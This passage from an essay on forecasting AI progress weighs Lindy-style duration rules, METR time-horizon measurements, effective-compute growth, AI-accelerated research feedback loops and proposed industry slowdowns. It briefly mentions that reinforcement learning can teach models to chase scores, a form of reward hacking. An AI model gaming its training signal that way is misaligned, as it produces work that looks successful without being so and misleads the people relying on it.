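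Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. Among 24 dogs whose owners worked or studied in his department, he found six that were more than ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 across the six bets. He declined. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

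Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, whereas his rule was for a dog chosen at random. He expected his 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. He could be right about the whole group and Caves about the old dogs, as Ord's analysis would predict. AI progress is a single case, and nobody knows how long trends of its kind usually last.

Gott also tested the rule on 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his Nature paper appeared. His 95% range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one still in office. That is about the success rate the rule predicts, but the range is so wide, with an upper end about 1,500 times its lower end, that the result barely tests the figures Alexander uses. In 1996 Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917, would next win it between 1999 and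 5077. They won in 2005. Gott counted this as a success, but Caves calculates that the rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by then. Giving every team an equal chance each year would have put the figure at 26%.

Predicting when the next transformer will arrive is comparable to predicting when the White Sox will next win the title. The baseball forecast improves if you know how many teams are competing and how often they play for the title. Knowing how many people are looking for a new AI paradigm, and how promising their ideas are, should likewise help, even if nobody can turn that into a precise probability.

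### Late observers and mixed company

Gott accepts that his rule fails when people observe something at a special time. He wouldn't use it at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. One of Alexander's readers raised the opposite worry, that most people hear about a trend only when it is near its peak.

To estimate how much this would matter, suppose the chance of noticing a trend grows steadily from zero at its start until its end. The probability that less than a fraction x of the trend is over when someone notices it is then x² instead of x, and the chance that it lasts more than r further years becomes (t/(t + r))². This is the formula with a = 2, so the chance that AI progress changes within two years rises to 40%. The objection is stronger for fads, which end soon after everybody has heard of them, than for AI. Researchers were plotting the growth of language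 models before most of the public had used one, and public attention doesn't use up whatever makes the models better.

A second problem is choosing what to compare AI with. Ord points out that radioactive isotopes as a whole follow Lindy's law, because those that have lasted a long time tend to be the stable ones. But no single isotope follows it, because an atom's chance of decaying never changes. Similarly, the rule might hold for technological trends in general but fail for the kind that includes AI.

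*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long stored facts last before newer ones replace them. In all six groups of facts from Wikipedia, and in nine of ten groups from a set of clinical records, older facts were less likely to need replacing, as Lindy's law predicts. The exception was chemotherapy drugs. Patients take these on a fixed schedule, so a drug that a patient has been taking for a long time is more likely to be near the end of its course. The results support the broad idea that things that have lasted longer are likely to last longer still, but not the particular formula Alexander uses. Testing that formula for AI would require a large collection of technological trends with known beginnings and ends.

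### Pleading ignorance

Alexander answers most of these objections by saying that Lindy's law is only for "conditions of true ignorance". Caves accepts nearly the same condition, and calls Gott's rule the best bet when we can't identify any time scales. The philosopher Bradley Monton attacked the rule in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush 2001), but added a note in 2005 saying that it was "mostly right" in the absence of other information. That year, *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton 2005) defended the rule's central idea but criticized some of the details.

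Gott's forecast for Bill Clinton shows how much other information can help. Clinton had been president for 127 days when the Nature paper appeared. Gott used that number alone to get a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Comparing Clinton with earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the two-term limit and the chances of re-election, death and removal from office narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795 more days. All three ranges included the actual figure, but nobody who knew about the two-term limit would have chosen the first.

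AI forecasters have nothing as firm as a two-term limit, but they aren't completely ignorant, because they know roughly how long it takes to build a data centre, which is the sort of time scale Caves had in mind. Lindy's law is useful mainly against a sceptic who says both that nobody understands AI progress and that it is about to stop, because if nobody understands it, the sceptic has no grounds for predicting that it will stop soon.

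Even such a sceptic has to choose a starting date and an exponent, a. Counting from 2012 with a = ½ gives a 6% chance of a change within two years, while counting from 2024 with a = 2 gives 75%. Alexander's 22% is a reasonable choice within that range, but ignorance alone is no reason to prefer it to the other values.

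## What capability measurements showed by late 2026

AI progress hadn't levelled off by November 2026, six months after Alexander's essays, and had sped up as measured by METR's time horizon. But METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, and figures from inside AI companies had raised doubts about how much the time horizon shows about ordinary work.

### The trend since May

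On 8 May 2026, a week before the first essay, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. It put the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In January METR (2026) had increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it still had too few hard tasks to find the limit of Mythos's ability. METR had already had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6.

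On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks, some far longer and some more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025.

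Most of this speed-up predates the essays. METR had already found a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models released since 2023. The further drop to 3.6 months may not mean much, because METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them.

The gap between the recent pace and the seven-month trend is harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours. With a doubling every seven months, the best model would not have reached 40 hours until the summer of 2027. Even if METR's new task lengths are twice as long as they should be and the true horizon is 20 hours, the old trend would not have reached that until about January 2027. The two-part curve of Ge and colleagues, which was due to fall below METR's exponential in July, has therefore been too low so far.

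Some people who expected fast progress also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, Cotra already thought this was much too conservative.

Broader measures show a similar pace. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time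 horizon, so the two rates imply doublings every 3.7 and 4.3 months. This makes it less likely that the pace is peculiar to METR's tasks, though it doesn't independently confirm the horizons, because the rule of thumb comes from models METR tested. METR also found that scores on well-specified tests were rising very roughly twice as fast at Anthropic as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

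### Why test scores flatten

Many charts of AI progress level off, because they show a percentage that can't exceed 100. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models from one another.

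A simple model shows why the score has to flatten. Let a be a model's ability and d the difficulty of the problems, and suppose that all the problems are equally hard:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Raising a score from 5% to 97.6% takes 6.65 units of ability. The table assumes that ability grows by this amount every fourteen months, both before and after the real scores.

| Date | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
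|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | −9.6 | 0.007% |
| July 2025 | −2.9 | 5% |
| September 2026 | 3.7 | 97.6% |
| November 2027 | 10.4 | 99.997% |

Ability rises equally in each interval, but the score rises by 5 points, then 93, then 2. A real test has problems of varying difficulty, so its score rises over a longer period but still can't exceed 100%. Neither a flat score near 100% nor a sudden jump in the middle is therefore evidence that AI has stopped improving or sped up. Finding out whether it has requires harder problems.

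Time horizons have no such limit in principle, because a task can be any length, but METR runs into the same problem whenever models can complete its longest tasks.

### Hours and difficulty

The finding by Nguyen and Fithian that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes might seem to undermine the straight line on METR's chart. It comes from a formula that they fitted in October 2026 to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks:

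log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t, α is the model's ability, and β sets how much difficulty matters. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR assumes f is a straight line, so each doubling of the time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend to fit the data, which is how the flat stretch appeared. Their formula also predicted results better than METR's on tasks they had left out of the fitting.

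Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. Most of that tenfold rise falls in the flat stretch, so the rise overstates how much more capable o1 was than GPT-4.

The overall trend still holds, because METR's estimate for each model draws on its results across all the tasks, which limits the effect of the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability itself, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart is therefore a better guide to the growth of ability than to the exact length of task a model can manage.

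Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate for tasks longer than METR's old maximum of about 30 hours. If a two-week task is only slightly harder for AI than a one-week task, horizons will double quickly without much gain in ability. If it is much harder, horizons will grow more slowly even while ability grows steadily. METR's recent doubling time could partly reflect either effect.

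### The objections of Marcus and Witkin

Marcus thinks 50% success is too low a bar and points out that Mythos would have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if the bar were 80% or 95%. METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon well, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow the same trend.

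The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of Mythos's horizon at higher success rates. Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. With that ratio, METR's formula makes the odds of success equal to the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the horizon is about ten minutes.

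If the curve keeps its slope, the 99% horizon will reach 16 hours after another 6.6 doublings. That would take two years at the recent pace, or almost four if it doubles every seven months. Requiring 99% reliability would then delay the date at which AI can do a given job, but it wouldn't change the shape of the trend. The delay could be much longer if the 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

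Other models often show the same all-or-nothing pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve, this would happen only about 60% of the time. A user who learns which tasks a model can do may therefore get reliable work from it, but retrying a failed task will often not help.

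Marcus also objects that METR tests software work, not general intelligence. He doubts that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, and notes that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. METR accepts this limit. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

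Time horizons may not work at all in some fields, because they mean little if longer tasks aren't reliably harder. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that how long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding video, and a similar result from Mertens and colleagues (2026) for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Marcus uses the term "trillion pound baby fallacy" for the assumption that AI will keep doubling just because it has doubled so far. A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling at that rate all the way to college. The comparison is persuasive because we know how much adults weigh, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Marcus also suggests several things that might stop the growth, including shortages of energy and chips, and methods that work only where a computer can check the answer. These are better reasons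 to expect a plateau than the comparison, though he gives no dates.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about the future of work. He points to the automatic scoring, the absence of other people, and METR's own statements that the tasks rarely require conserving a limited resource and seldom penalise mistakes. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

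Witkin also argues that the people whose times set the scale are too small and biased a sample. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would distort the doubling time too, and that is a real possibility because METR has few human timings for its longest tasks.

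Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far, because newer models complete long tasks that older ones couldn't under the same rules and scoring. That improvement is real even if the hour figures are wrong. His criticism is strongest against people who treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of somebody's job.

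### Tasks that need judgment

In November, METR tried to test some of what its earlier tasks left out. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. None was good enough for METR to use. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

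Faisal writes that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But the new set contains too few tasks of this kind for METR to work out a doubling time for judgment, as it does for software. Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

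These results fit the sceptics' view that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. The one comparison over time shows judgment improving too, so the results don't show a plateau there. But the strongest evidence for exponential growth doesn't measure judgment, which many jobs require and which is needed to choose what to research next.

### Research inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure how agents do on work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied greatly with the kind of work.

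| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Agents still needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

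These rates are far lower than METR's horizons suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a success curve like Mythos's should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He estimates that the horizon for real work is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible assignments and faulty tools. The 80% horizons he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. By Naam's figures, the original AI 2027 scenario, which Alexander helped write, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

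Both sets of numbers can be right, because they measure different things. Part of the gap comes from whose working times are used to measure task length. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same repairs. If OpenAI and Google estimate times for people who know their systems, adjusting for that difference could shrink the gap from 33 or 41 times to between two and eight times. Vague instructions, unfamiliar tools and stricter standards for finished work could account for the rest.

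Impossible assignments greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of the jobs that researchers hand over can't be done as described, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all jobs. Its odds of success on possible jobs must then be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length on a curve like Mythos's. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says uncertainty about the adjustment's size doesn't change his conclusions much.

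Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Judging by OpenAI's published percentages, this could have happened even while agents were getting much better at long tasks. A METR-style curve through the two March figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures puts it at about two and a quarter hours. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's latest rate but faster than its original one.

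At an 80% success rate, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These estimates are very rough, because changing March's 13% success rate by one percentage point would move the first figure to 9 or 17 minutes. But they show how the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moves. Agents began to complete many more long jobs without becoming nearly perfect at short ones.

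OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers now delegate harder problems, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly. Either change would also affect Naam's comparison.

If the gap stayed at 40 times, real work would trail METR's tasks by a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent pace. If the gap keeps widening, METR's horizons could go on doubling for years while the length of the jobs people can safely hand over grows much more slowly. Naam's comparison over time covers only four months at one company, which is too short to show whether the difference will last.

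## What drives AI progress and how long it can last

Alexander ends his Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids by asking anyone who claims to know why AI progress will level off what their model is. He also asks whether they have calculated "the obvious things, like projected data center growth and speed of algorithmic progress". Forecasters usually combine those two things into one quantity, effective compute.

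### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a better method reaches the same ability with a third of the computing, effective compute triples even though nobody has bought a chip. The full product is

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × length of the training run × algorithmic efficiency

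Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives recent growth rates based on Epoch AI data. The first three factors, which make up physical compute, together grow 3.6-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, so effective compute grows nearly elevenfold.

Because the factors multiply, their doublings add. Physical computing contributes about 1.85 doublings a year and algorithms about 1.58.

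| Scenario | Growth in computing per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.8× | 3.5 months |
| Computing slows | 1.5× | 3.0× | 4.5× | 5.5 months |
| Computing stops growing | 1.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 7.6 months |
| Computing stops growing and algorithms improve half as fast | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7× | 15 months |

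If companies stopped adding computing power, algorithmic progress would still triple effective compute every year. Growth would slow by a little more than half, so the line on a logarithmic chart would become less steep but not flat. Effective compute would plateau only if algorithmic progress also stopped.

Slower growth in computing might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. Many algorithmic improvements also help much more at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once a company lacks the computing power to exploit them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found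 methods suited to ever larger computers because those were the ones they could use. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

A model built from these quantities can have the right structure and still give the wrong date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much computing AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when effective compute would reach that amount. Her answer centred on the 2050s. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%.

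Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because researchers could aim directly at a simple test but not at a kind of AI that nobody had trained yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't used up the easy ideas. If computing grows 3.6-fold a year, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes about nine years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and less than six at the faster rate measured later. So a sceptic who answers Alexander with a model may still be badly wrong, and so may an optimist.

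### How much comes from algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at frontier scale to tenfold for the whole process. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, a halt in computing growth would remove about 42% of the growth in effective compute instead of 54%.

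Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan also compared models' abilities with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, 0.876, but a lower score, 137.

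The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't show up in the loss. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of algorithms, but they show that a company can make large gains without a better base model.

In the Wharton paper, Ge and colleagues thought that base ability had flattened and that all further progress was coming from reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own loss figures, its pretraining improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But it began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was huge. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured loss. If the figures are right, Ge and colleagues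 correctly spotted a flat stretch in one company's base models but were wrong to fit a curve that stays flat forever.

### Chips, money, power and data

The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). A sceptic could reasonably expect this growth to slow, because much of it drew on existing resources, a head start the industry can use only once. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Vast amounts of text were already in digital form. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the total stock of AI chips is still growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The computing used in individual training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, but good data have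 been scarce since 2024.

Money sets a firmer limit. An industry that spent 1% of the world's output and tripled its spending every year would need all of it in a little over four years. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, though cheaper chips would still add computing power. Investors currently provide most of what AI companies spend, but revenue is catching up quickly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows that the combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Those figures make a funding crisis in the next year or so look less likely, but eightfold growth can't last long either.

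Electricity supply and politics could slow construction before funding runs out. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in three years.

Data is the hardest input to forecast, because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. Some researchers think most apparent algorithmic progress really comes from better data. Companies can probably benefit from filtering out bad text only once, but they can keep building new environments for reinforcement learning, and AI can help build them. Alexander writes that researchers keep getting over "data walls", but nobody knows for how long.

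### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model, which Alexander expects sceptics to know, extends METR's time horizon as effective compute grows, until AI can do all of a leading company's coding. It then simulates the company's research. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, while "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, determines how much it learns from each. AI takes over the coding first and surpasses human research taste later. Algorithms then improve faster, which produces better AI.

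The best-known criticism is of an earlier version, which the group published with AI 2027. A blogger who writes as titotal objected to one of its main assumptions, that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

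On such a curve, AI reaches every possible horizon within 40 months, whether it starts from four hours or four seconds. The forecast depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape and hardly at all on what AI can do today. The shape could still be right, since someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. But METR's data couldn't establish that, for much the same reason they couldn't locate the ceiling of an S-curve. The AI Futures Project's rebuilt model of December 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later than its old one had.

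Both versions depend on AI speeding up AI research, so anyone disputing their dates needs a view on how large that speedup is.

### When progress feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, reduce the question to a product of three numbers:

L = r · s · c

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, and it shrinks as ideas become harder to find. The second number, s, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If L is above 1, each gain in AI's research ability more than makes up for the next one being harder, and progress keeps accelerating even if companies add no more researchers or chips. If L is below 1, the effect fades unless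 companies keep adding researchers or chips.

Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Based on data from past models, c is about 6.5. L therefore exceeds 1 if s is above roughly 0.15, which means that one more point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%.

s is hard to measure, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff said that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% a point, which makes L about 0.56. The staff probably overstated their gain, and engineers' time is only part of research, so the true figure for that period may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues also think that s is rising.

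A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If L is 0.56, an initial gain of 1% leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The total is the original gain multiplied by 1/(1 − L), which is about 2.3 here.

| Strength of the loop, L | Eventual speed-up, 1/(1 − L) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1× |
| 0.2 | 1.25× |
| 0.56 | 2.3× |
| 0.9 | 10× |
| 1 or more | No limit in this model |

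Naam thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which on this scale puts the current L between 0.1 and 0.2. He points to diminishing returns and to OpenAI's internal data, in which agents needed human help with 14% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An AI that did research alone would have to complete many such tasks in a row.

Other calculations put the loop much closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work on the tasks it already has. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli found that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is right at the borderline.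 Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, and almost half the uncertainty came from not knowing how fast efficiency is improving.

Even a loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only briefly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, training would still need half as much computing as before, so the gain can't exceed a factor of two until AI can improve the other process as well. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely because they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A series of spurts, each ending at a bottleneck, would be another chain of S-curves.

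### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, looking for evidence of the loop. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and about 15 interviews with staff. METR published its report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence, and its best guess was that the rate had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

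METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. New data, new staff or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, notes that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits this explanation.

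Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the 80% figure, which matters most for the feedback loop.

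The published scores allow other interpretations. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which would have produced a one-off jump. After allowing for that, he gets a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. METR says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In April, Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which can be developed without AI doing any research.

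On the other side, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the scores, which were the main evidence Anthropic let it publish. Tadepalli tried to use public data to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced.

Staff surveys suggest larger gains, which METR rightly distrusts. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At face value, a doubling within 4.6 index points, about as much as the index has recently risen every four months, would put s above the 15% threshold. But people answered the polls quickly, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole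 company 12 times as fast. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used a less subjective figure, an eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic contributor adds per day. He concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's numbers can be compared with the table above. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, which would correspond to an L of 0.42. Ord's figure of 1.4 would imply an L of about 0.24, not far above Naam's range. Both values of L are well below 1, but a single year can't show whether the speed-up has finished growing. A loop just past the threshold could also have doubled the pace so far.

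Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's report weakens that part of his case, but returns may still be diminishing, as Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue in an economic analysis summarised on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. They accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's result is compatible with this because training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, so Anthropic has not shown that it could maintain its pace on a fixed budget. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress could plateau when investors stop increasing their spending, unless AI has by then become good enough at research to make up the difference.

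METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiments and data, and saw nothing likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident, having changed its mind several times during the study, and its judgment covers only tasks that are easy to check. Still, the people with the best access to one leading company's inputs didn't find the plateau that a sceptic would need to predict for 2027.

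### A plateau by choice

Progress can also stop because people decide to stop it. Alexander cites a lack of will, as well as the limits of engines, to explain why the airspeed record still stands. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the AI industry on 12 September 2026 to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

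Later proposals were more specific. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a shared speed limit based on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. He preferred tests of finished models, independent auditors working within the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei suggested a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build its successor. If a new generation normally took six months, a 90-day delay would extend that to nine months and cut the pace by a third.

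These plans would slow progress without stopping it. Smith calculates that halving the rate of progress would move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks the commercial and military advantages of continuing make an outright halt impossible. The comparison with aviation supports him. Airspeed stalled because hardly anyone wanted to pay for more of it, while AI companies' revenue is multiplying every year. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei admits Anthropic is racing, and METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their old rate since October 2025, almost a year before Amodei called for restraint.

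The prospect of a deliberate slowdown would also be an odd reason for complacency. Companies and governments will agree to slow down only if they think advanced AI may be close and dangerous, so anyone who is complacent for this reason is depending on other people being worried.

### Where the forecasters disagree

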